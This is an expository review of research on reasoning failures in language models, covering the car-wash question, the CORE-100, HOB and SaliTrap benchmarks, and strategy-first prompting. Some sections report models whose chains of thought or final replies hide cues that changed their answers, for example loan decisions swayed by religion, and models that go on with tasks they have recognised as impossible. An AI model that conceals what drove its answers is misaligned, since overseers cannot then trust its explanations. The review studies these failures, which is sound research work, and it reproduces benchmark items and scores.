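| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, first favours driving | Car wash, first favours driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
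| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for instance, still favours walking to a car wash one kilometre away.

GPT-OSS-120B is the only model of the seven that gives the right answer at short distances, but its curve has the same shape as the others. At 10 metres, the need for the car lowered its score by 3.0 points, from 0.9 to −2.1, and GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.9 points, from 4.6 to 2.7. The drop was somewhat bigger for the larger model, but the main difference is that its score barely favoured walking to begin with. If it had started at 4.6, a drop of 3.0 would have left it at 1.6, and the model would have advised walking too.

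GPT-OSS-120B's answers to other questions support this reading. For replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, it favoured walking at 10 metres and switched to driving only at 100 metres. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason, its answer was to drive in only one of ten attempts.

The gap between the two curves is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 points at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances, and a high correlation shows only that two curves rise and fall together. The scores also come from an artificial situation, because the researchers started the model's reply with "Final:" and measured what it would write next, which left it no chance to write any steps. This captures the model's initial preference, which matters for method selection, but a chain of thought might lead to another answer. GPT-OSS-20B even favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres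 away, which is probably not the answer it would give after reasoning.

In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip with a blank. Blanking out the distance changed the score more than blanking out the purpose in all seven models, but the ratio between the two effects ranged from 1.3 to 37, so the test shows little more than which effect is larger.

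A requirement that only shifts the score can still produce the right answer if the shift is large enough. The researchers also varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the person needed. Price affected the scores much as distance had, but at every price, five of the six models chose the business that could do the job. When the task was to get a heavy purchase home, four of the six always gave answers that took the weight into account. A model that answers these questions correctly may therefore weigh the cue against the requirement in the same way as a model that fails the car-wash question.

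### Which requirements do models miss?

Li, Zhang and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to test whether models make similar mistakes with other errands. It contains 500 prompts about everyday decisions, and 14 models answered each one ten times. The cue might be a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a misleading name. The hidden constraints fall into five groups. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the basic version of the questions in each group.

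| What the tempting answer overlooks | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition fails | The car has a flat tyre, so it isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
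| A step or time window is missing | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

The car-wash type is the hardest. Llama 4 Scout solved 29.4% of these questions but 95.9% of those with a failed precondition, possibly because the tempting action usually fails visibly in the other groups. For example, a person can't carry a sofa home. But anyone can walk to a car wash, and the problem appears only when they arrive without the car.

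Accuracy also rose as the cue grew weaker. Average accuracy across 19 scenarios, each with three versions, was 70.0% with a strong cue such as "literally 50 meters", 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This fits the distance sweeps, but it doesn't show that the models identified the constraint more often. Most people would drive to a car wash two miles away whatever their reason for going, so a model that relies only on distance gets that version right. The three car-wash versions also leave out the sentence about washing the car, so a person asking whether to walk 50 metres to the car wash might only want to check its prices.

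HOB includes 141 questions from which the researchers removed the constraint. In the car-wash example, the person now wants to pick up a gift card from the counter, so they should walk. The 14 models averaged 73.9% on these questions, compared with 84.2% on the questions with a constraint. Many models evidently chose the cautious option even when they didn't need to. However, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4% of the pairs met the researchers' later standard for a minimal pair, so the other changes could also have affected the answers. HOB also uses another language model to grade the answers, and that model makes some mistakes.

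### Giving credit for always saying "drive"

Researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. The two versions of each question differ in length by at most two words. A made-up example is "I'm going to the car wash to clean my car" and "I'm going to the car wash to meet my boss". The model chooses between two fixed answers, so nobody has to interpret its reply.

Five human raters answered each version of every pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters preferred one action in the first version and at least four preferred the other action in the second. The selection took three rounds and 141 candidates, partly because some of the supposed constraints were doubtful. One discarded question assumed that a jewellery shop can't replace a watch battery, but many can.

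The score uses two proportions. Let p_A be how often a model picks the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it picks the same action when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model gets the second version right when it does not pick the constrained action, which happens with probability 1 − p_R. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two versions, is therefore

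(p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 always respected the constraint when it applied, so its p_A is 1.00. It also chose the constrained action in 18% of its answers when the constraint was absent, so its p_R is 0.18. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is 1.82 / 2 = 0.91.

A program that always picks the constrained action, regardless of the question, would score 100% on the questions where the constraint applies, the same as Claude Opus 4.6. But its p_R would also be 1.00, so its selectivity would be zero and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, which is chance level. A test with only questions about washing the car can't distinguish this program from a model that reasons correctly about the errand.

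The table compares the ten models tested in July 2026 with the human raters. The last column gives p_A for only the 16 car-wash-type questions.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | p_A, car-wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
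| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
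| Always the constrained action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

(The selectivities and balanced accuracies come from unrounded proportions.)

Counting only the questions where the constraint applies raises every model's score by 4 to 11 percentage points. It also changes the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters, and the next few models came close. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers used the raters' answers to decide which questions to keep, which probably raised the human scores. The 22 raters were also trained and paid. Rapidata's 10,000 participants, who chose between two buttons and had no training, did much worse on the original question than these raters did on CORE-100.

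Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though in practice one is often worse. Someone who drives 50 metres to meet their boss wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to the car wash to clean their car has to go back for it. When the constraint is absent, the "right" answer is what most people prefer, and the other action would often work as well. A user might reasonably choose a model that errs towards caution. But selectivity is meant to measure whether the model noticed the requirement, which a cautious answer doesn't show.

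Eight of the ten models had their lowest p_A on car-wash questions, and the other two scored at least 0.97 on every type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 respected the constraint in all its answers to the other four types of question but in only 47% of its answers to the car-wash type, a weakness that its overall score of 0.92 does not show.

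### Do the models know that the car must be there?

CORE-100 also includes a version of each question that states the requirement, for example that a couch is too heavy to carry. Adding this raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from about 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A clause of similar length that didn't mention the requirement had almost no effect. The models could evidently use the requirement once it was stated, so an inability to follow its consequences is unlikely to explain their errors. They may not have worked out the requirement for themselves.

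In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether the prompt contained a hidden constraint. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the signal it detected correlated only weakly with which answer the model favoured (0.13 and 0.22).

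They then copied part of a model's internal state from a prompt that states the constraint into its processing of the same question without that statement. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the score 6.4 points towards the right answer, on the same logarithmic scale as the distance sweeps. The score changed by only 0.8 points when the question had no such constraint, so the copying didn't simply push the model towards the cautious answer everywhere. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had practically no effect.

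Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the constraint but fail to use it when they decide. The result for Qwen3-14B is good evidence for this. The classifier is weaker evidence because this experiment used the looser HOB pairs, so a difference in internal state between "get my car washed" and "pick up a gift card" may only reflect the different errands. The classifier had to work on scenarios that weren't in its training data, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For GPT-OSS-20B, the failed copying leaves open whether the model encodes the constraint in a usable form at all. The researchers may also have copied the wrong part, since they changed only one layer of the network.

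*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports a less technical observation that supports the same conclusion. After a model wrote down that its task was to get the car to the car wash, it advised driving, although the prompt had given it no new facts.

### Newer models and a famous question

Several people have repeated the test on newer systems. *The Carwash Test* covers dozens of configurations tested between March and May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, with the car wash now 100 feet away. The tester opens a new chat, asks once and records the first answer. Some answers are good. In an essay from the same series, Claude Opus 4.6 replies, "Drive. The car's the thing that needs washing, not you."

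A single answer is weak evidence about a model, however. In Wunderlich's test, Kimi K2.5 was right on the first attempt but in only five of the ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times. CORE-100 avoids this problem by asking each question seven times, but it doesn't include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or any model released after July 2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a related test. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score but avoided only 54.8% of the traps.

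The question's fame makes newer results harder to interpret, because a model may have read the answer. This has certainly happened with models that can search the web. On Opper's page of answers to the question, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommends taking the car and mentions "the AI car wash test" and other models' mistakes on it. In February, it had based its correct answers on calories and emissions. *The Car Wash Test* describes another model that used Google to find out where the test came from.

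Models without web access could have learned the answer only in training. Wunderlich's test appeared on 19 February, four days after someone posted the question on the social network Mastodon, so the models in it are very unlikely to have learned it that way. One of the five models that were right every time was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and relatively old model, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten. Success on this question is therefore a poor guide to general ability, even when models haven't seen the answer in training.

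Models trained after the original question became well known may have memorised the answer, so a correct response is weak evidence of reasoning. Minimal pairs offer some protection, because a model that has only memorised "car wash, so drive" will also tell people to drive there to meet their boss, and its selectivity won't improve. Testing related errands also helps. The CORE-100 results on new tyres show that most models still hadn't learned to check whether the car has to be there, despite months of publicity about the car wash question.

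These results don't show how much the publicity has raised scores. One way to test this would be to give the famous question and several new errands of the same type to models trained before and after February 2026. If the later models did better only on the car wash question, they probably learned its answer. Similar gains on the new errands would suggest that they had become better at noticing what a task requires.

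## Why do later steps often fail to correct a wrong start?

If a model starts by recommending a walk to the car wash, its later steps could still take into account that the car has to be there too. Models sometimes correct themselves this way, but often the later steps only justify the first answer. This may be due partly to the text the model has already written and partly to its training.

### Building on what is already written

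A wrong answer or formula in the first line becomes part of the text that every later step builds on. If a reply opens with "Short answer: Walk", the model has to either justify walking or contradict itself.

In *Preemptive Answer “Attacks” on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, Qi and Xu (2024) asked a model to calculate 1 + 3 + 5 + 3232 × 3 and to state the answer before the steps. It answered 9704, which is one too low. Its steps then correctly reached 9 + 9696, but it wrote the sum as "9705-1" and confirmed its original answer.

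The researchers measured the effect on 500 questions from each of six tests. In one condition, the model had to answer before reasoning. In another, they inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as a message from the user. The table shows accuracy on four of the tests when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | Model | Reasoning first | Own answer first | Wrong answer inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
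| GSM8K (school maths) | ChatGPT | 74.4% | 63.0% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-4 | 88.6% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| MATH (harder maths) | ChatGPT | 40.8% | 27.0% | 30.8% |
| MATH (harder maths) | GPT-4 | 50.7% | 46.9% | 40.3% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | ChatGPT | 52.1% | 47.4% | 26.5% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | GPT-4 | 54.9% | 48.3% | 39.8% |
| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | ChatGPT | 65.4% | 37.4% | 34.1% |
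| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | GPT-4 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 72.0% |

Deference to the user may be one reason an inserted answer misleads a model, but it can't be the only one, because ChatGPT's own early answers did more harm than the inserted ones on both maths tests. However, a model that has to answer first may treat the steps as a request to justify its answer rather than check it. GPT-4 was usually more robust than ChatGPT, and both models are now old.

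Asking ChatGPT to review its work helped only partly. The researchers looked at questions that it normally got right but got wrong after they inserted an answer. On GSM8K, it missed 24% of these errors, noticed but failed to fix 38%, and fixed the other 38%. On StrategyQA, it missed 90%. Restating the problem also helped but did not remove the effect.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut off models' long chains of thought after the first step, which could be a long passage, and had the models answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full chain was 40% lower on average. The gap remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty, so the tendency of hard questions to cause both early and late errors does not fully explain it.

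They then tested the effect directly by giving each model a nearly complete correct solution as its first step, or the same solution with the result changed by 1 or 10. The change reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a small version of DeepSeek R1 and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. These drops probably overstate the usual risk, since a model has good reason to rely on an almost finished solution. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4% across the eight models tested.

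A wrong method might be harder to correct than a wrong number, and Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) help to explain why in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They changed a number in correct solutions to school maths problems and let the models continue. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often from a number miscopied from earlier text, and least often when a later step had already repeated the wrong number.

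A wrongly chosen formula may be especially hard to catch because the text contains no correct version to compare it with and the later steps all rely on it. A general warning may not help much. When Yee and colleagues told models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes", GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered from errors slightly more often, but Llama 3 showed no detectable improvement.

### First impressions

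A model may also favour an answer before it has written anything. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". DeepSeek R1's immediate guess is two. When it reasons, it correctly counts three, but then it keeps rechecking.

To measure such guesses, the researchers made three reasoning models skip their reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. They compared these guesses with the model's answer after normal reasoning and split the questions in half by the size of the difference. On tests of letter counting, logic and competition maths, the chains of thought were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. The extra text came after the models' first answer, which took about as long to reach in both halves, so harder questions don't seem to explain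 the difference in length.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model had reached an answer in its reasoning. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy barely changed on letter counting and rose on the harder tests. However, the largest gain, from 36.7% to 46.7%, came from only three more correct answers on 30 competition problems.

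Rereading the question may revive the first guess. In one model, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model wrote words such as "wait". But rereading is also how a model would discover a hidden constraint. For example, if a model had decided to walk to the car wash, deleting the question would remove its best chance of noticing that the car needs washing.

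The models in this research often overcame their first impressions, so it mostly shows that they wasted effort. DeepSeek R1's immediate guesses were right on 55.8% of the Chinese letter-counting questions, and its answers after reasoning were right on 99.2%, so it must have corrected about 98% of its wrong guesses. On competition problems from 2024, reasoning raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 76.7%.

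In other tests, more of the early errors persisted. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked models for an immediate answer and then had them solve the same question with full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and in 62% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A much larger Qwen model repeated 32% of its errors on MMLU-Pro and 59% on MuSR. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a question with only a few possible answers has few wrong ones to choose from. The figures also don't show that the first answer caused the second, because the same weakness could have produced both.

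More reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final answer, Shen and Yao asked it to choose between the two without labelling them. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that one 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. They interpret this as a preference for longer reasoning, but the model may instead have solved the question again and reached the same final answer.

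*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool, a simple kind of method selection. A classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal state, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Changing that state reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought.

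Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. So the later steps rarely corrected anything, but we can't tell from this how often the answer was wrong.

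### Associations learned in training

If a model's first guess comes from training, changing what the model has learned should change both the guess and the reasoning that follows. Dang and colleagues tested this by training a model on 50 statements about each of a set of letter-counting questions. On questions where the model's guesses had been close to its reasoned answers, training on false statements lengthened its reasoning by 28% and lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with training on false statements about other questions. On questions where its guesses had been far off, true statements shortened its reasoning by 31% and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%, again compared with statements about other questions.

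A learned association can affect every attempt, so starting again may not help. Shen and Yao had models answer each question 20 times and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to match, and for many questions they were all the same.

Asking different models might avoid a shared error. When Qwen3-4B's answers at two stages of reasoning disagreed, Shen and Yao had three other models answer the question without seeing either answer. This raised accuracy from 59% to 66% on MuSiQue, the multi-hop test. However, the three included much larger models, whose greater ability may explain some of the improvement.

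*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined what such associations look like inside four models as they completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models combined many narrow rules instead of working through the digits and borrowing where necessary, as a person usually would. Each rule was carried out by individual neurons, the small units that make up the network. One neuron responds strongly when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule has only a small effect, but together they make 158 the most probable answer.

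Researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to recognisable rules. To check that the model used these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on sums that didn't fit it. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had enough relevant rules, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly too weak.

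These results concern only how a model carries out a given operation, because every prompt already contained a plus, minus, multiplication or division sign. In the butter problem, the model has to decide whether "2 cents less" calls for addition or subtraction before it can apply such rules. If it wrongly chose subtraction, it would presumably use the rules to calculate 65 − 2 just as it would for a correct subtraction.

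Models may also choose methods by adding up many weak associations. The car-wash scores changed gradually with distance, which fits this idea, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would use pairs of word problems in which "less" requires different operations. Researchers could copy parts of the model's internal state from one problem to the other and see which parts change the operation it chooses.

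### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model can recognise what is wrong with a task and do it anyway. Wu and colleagues studied this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks, each with an impossible premise hidden among details that include six numbers on average. In one task, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel. The prompt gives the walking speed, the load limit and the cost per trip, and the model has to say how many trips the job will take, but the sand would run out of the funnel. Other tasks involve studying to raise the mark on an exam that is already over, or paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens.

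To pass, a model has to point out that the task is impossible and decline to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 8.8%. Models did worse on tasks with more numbers, although those tasks may have differed in other ways.

The low scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap. They kept only tasks that made a model fail, and when a model spotted a trap too easily, they had the task rewritten to hide the trap better. Four of the 12 models they later evaluated, including the top two, had been used in this selection. They acknowledge that the test exposes weaknesses but can't show how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use.

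It also has no feasible tasks for comparison, so a model that tends to find fault with any request would have an advantage, just as a model that always answers "drive" would on a test made only of car-wash questions. Replacing the funnel with a bucket would give a minimal pair and show whether a model objects only when the task is impossible.

Models sometimes recognise the trap and comply anyway, but less often than the published percentages suggest. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap, and Kimi K2 in 81.8%. These percentages cover only failures, comparing answers in which the model raised the problem early and carried on with answers in which it raised the problem late. They leave out every case in which a model recognised the trap and correctly declined. If we include those refusals, the published rates imply that both models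 complied in about 56% of the cases where they recognised the trap. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure falls from 53.1% to about 17%.

Even 56% is high, and the behavior resembles a model judging a formula invalid and then using it. But some of these answers are less bad than others. A shopper with 280 yuan of goods, a 30-yuan discount and some tokens might find it useful to be told that the shop won't accept tokens and that the bill comes to 250 yuan. SaliTrap might count that answer as a failure because the model did the calculation.

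Wu and colleagues then went back to cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but complied. They removed the task and asked only whether the impossible step was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. Keeping the task and adding a hint that it might be impossible worked about as well for three models, but worked in only 60% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6.

This shows that the models usually had the knowledge they needed in these cases, as expected, since they had already pointed out the problem. It doesn't show this for tasks where a model never pointed out the problem, and there the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it.

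The researchers also tried adding an instruction before every task, with two models. The table shows how often each model avoided the trap.

| Added instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check first whether the tools, materials and conditions suit the task | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| The question may contain an impossible premise, so read it critically | 47.8% | 34.7% |
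| State whether the premise is feasible, then either stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |

All three instructions helped, but the one that required an explicit verdict helped least. With that instruction, GLM-5.1 did the task without any objection in only 0.2% of its answers, yet it avoided the trap in just 43.8%. In most of the remaining answers, it apparently raised the problem and then did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues suggest that a fixed format encourages a superficial check that the model then ignores. The test included no feasible tasks, so we can't tell how often these instructions would make models reject reasonable requests.

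### Cues that the chain of thought leaves out

Reading the chain of thought sometimes reveals the cue. Most of the wrong car-wash answers mentioned the short distance. But a cue can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this finding to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in worked examples. These features influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding hints that pointed to particular answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

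Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer before only 35.5% of the time.

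DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and grading may also have differed, so both figures depend on how the test was run. Young also counted a hint as influential whenever the answer changed to match it, although this will occasionally happen by chance.

A user who sees only the final reply learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its final replies.

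The written steps can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models often gave the same answer after researchers corrupted or shortened their reasoning. Yee and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a wrong number and still reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning into the chains of thought of 12 open models and judged 49.7% of the results unfaithful. Most of these involved unexplained changes of position, including silent corrections. The percentage may also include cases where a model openly rejected the flawed reasoning and returned to its original answer, because their definition can also count these as unfaithful.

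Changing one detail of the task and comparing the answers is therefore a better way to test whether that detail affects the answer than reading the reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They used pairs of applications that differed in one detail, and looked for details that changed a model's decisions but that the model rarely gave as a reason.

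Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions on two loan applications with identical finances because of a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same level of debt as too high in one case and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The method also detected influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the formality of the writing.

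## How does strategy-first prompting work, and what gains are reported?

If later steps often fail to undo a bad start, one remedy is to make the model choose its method deliberately before it starts solving. Wang and colleagues' Strategic Chain-of-Thought does this with a single prompt. They were concerned mainly with steering models away from methods that are valid but easy to get wrong, and less with misleading wording.

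Their example is the sum of all whole numbers from −25 to 23. A model can pair the numbers that cancel out, such as −23 and 23, which leaves −25 and −24. It can also multiply the number of terms by the average of the first and the last:

49 × (−25 + 23)/2 = −49

Both methods are correct, but Wang and colleagues consider the first less reliable because its intermediate steps are more complex. A higher score on ordinary test questions could come from choosing the more reliable of two valid methods or from rejecting a wrong method that a surface cue suggests.

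### One prompt, several workflows

The prompt first gives the model a role, such as a highly skilled mathematician. A workflow then tells it to identify methods that could solve the problem, pick the most efficient and practical one, and apply it step by step. A short list of rules forbids brute force and sets the format of the answer. The question comes last, and the model carries out the whole workflow in one reply.

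The workflow depends on the subject. The physics prompt includes instructions to identify keywords and formulas, and also to rule out irrelevant answer options and pay attention to the conditions in the problem. The multi-hop prompt uses simpler sub-questions instead of a formula.

One workflow specifies every step, so the model has no choices to make. It is for the object-tracking test, in which three people swap coloured balls and the model has to say who ends up with which. The prompt tells the model to list who holds each ball at the start, update the list after every swap and then read off the answer.

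A puzzle about a frog shows the prompt working as intended. The frog is at the bottom of a 30-metre well, climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. Under the plain prompt, the model reasoned that the frog gains one metre a day and needs 30 days. Under the strategy-first prompt, it noted that the frog doesn't slip back once it is out. Before day n the frog has gained n − 1 metres, and that day it climbs 3 more, so it escapes when

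(n − 1) + 3 ≥ 30

which first happens on day 28. The net gain of one metre a day probably misled the model here, which makes this a better example of a misleading cue than the capacitor problem. It is still only one pair of answers.

Wang and colleagues also built a version that adds worked examples. They ran the strategy-first prompt on training questions and stored the replies that reached the right answer. For a new question, the model first writes only a strategy. The system finds the stored reply with the most similar strategy and adds it to the prompt as an example. The model then solves the question.

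This design assumes that a right answer came from a sound strategy. But a model that always averages two speeds will solve the half-time version of the cycling problem, and its reply would go into the collection. Retrieval could also reinforce an error. If a cue leads a model to the wrong strategy, the model will search for examples of that strategy.

### Results on eight tests

The table shows accuracy for the two models that Wang and colleagues ran on every test, without worked examples.

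| Test | Llama3-8B, plain | Llama3-8B, strategy first | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, strategy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.11% | 73.16% | 36.26% | 38.97% |
| MathQA (maths problems) | 56.33% | 56.67% | 30.00% | 30.44% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 49.61% | 51.85% | 29.13% | 33.60% |
| MMLU (high-school maths) | 46.67% | 50.00% | 29.75% | 32.35% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.60% | 78.02% | 67.20% | 72.20% |
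| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | 64.60% | 68.56% | 56.22% | 61.89% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.13% | 74.00% | 61.80% | 68.00% |
| Object tracking | 44.27% | 68.40% | 21.40% | 24.75% |

Llama3-8B gained 6.9 points on average and Mistral-7B gained 3.8. Most of Llama's gain came from GSM8K and object tracking, and its average gain on the other six tests was only 1.7 points. The object-tracking result shows that supplying a good procedure helps, but it can't show that the model became better at choosing one.

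ARC-Challenge is the only one of the eight tests that Wang and colleagues classify as physical reasoning. One model's score on it rose and the other's fell. The test consists of multiple-choice questions from school science, few of which require a formula, so none of the eight tests measures whether the prompt helps a model select the right physics formula. The paper's only evidence that it does is the capacitor problem.

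### A doubtful baseline

The 21-point gain on GSM8K is the most impressive result, but the starting score of 52.11% needs checking. The model that Wang and colleagues call Llama3-8B is Llama3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, published by a group called FlagAlpha, not Meta's own release. Meta's published GSM8K score for the original model would offer a useful but rough comparison, since the models differ. Rerunning both prompts on the original would be a better check.

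Another result suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer several times and take the most frequent answer. With Llama3-8B, this lowered the GSM8K score to 48.48%. A different group, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), used the same technique with GPT-3 in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* and raised its score on that test from 56.4% to 70.7%. The scoring on GSM8K may explain Llama's result, because it required an exact match with the expected answer. If Llama often solved the problem but wrote the answer in the wrong form, voting wouldn't help, but a prompt that led it to use the right form would.

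Some of the failures shown for the plain prompt have little to do with choosing a method. Asked for a number divisible by both 9 and 12, the model started sensibly and then wrote the factor 3² over and over. Wang and colleagues describe a similar fault in Mistral-7B, which tended to repeat its answer to GSM8K questions until it reached the length limit. Its replies averaged 859 tokens under the plain prompt and 612 under the strategy-first prompt. In the other five comparisons of length, the strategy-first replies were longer, averaging about 1.5 times the length of the plain-prompt replies.

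Other failures involve the method. In one problem, Jordan plays video games for two hours a day, and the model must work out how much he would earn in a week if he spent that time working for $10 an hour. In the plain answer, the model subtracted the two hours from the seven days of the week, got five hours of work a day, and reached $350. In the strategy-first answer, it multiplied two hours by seven days and correctly reached $140. Wang and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type, so it is unknown how many of the 21 points come from errors like this one.

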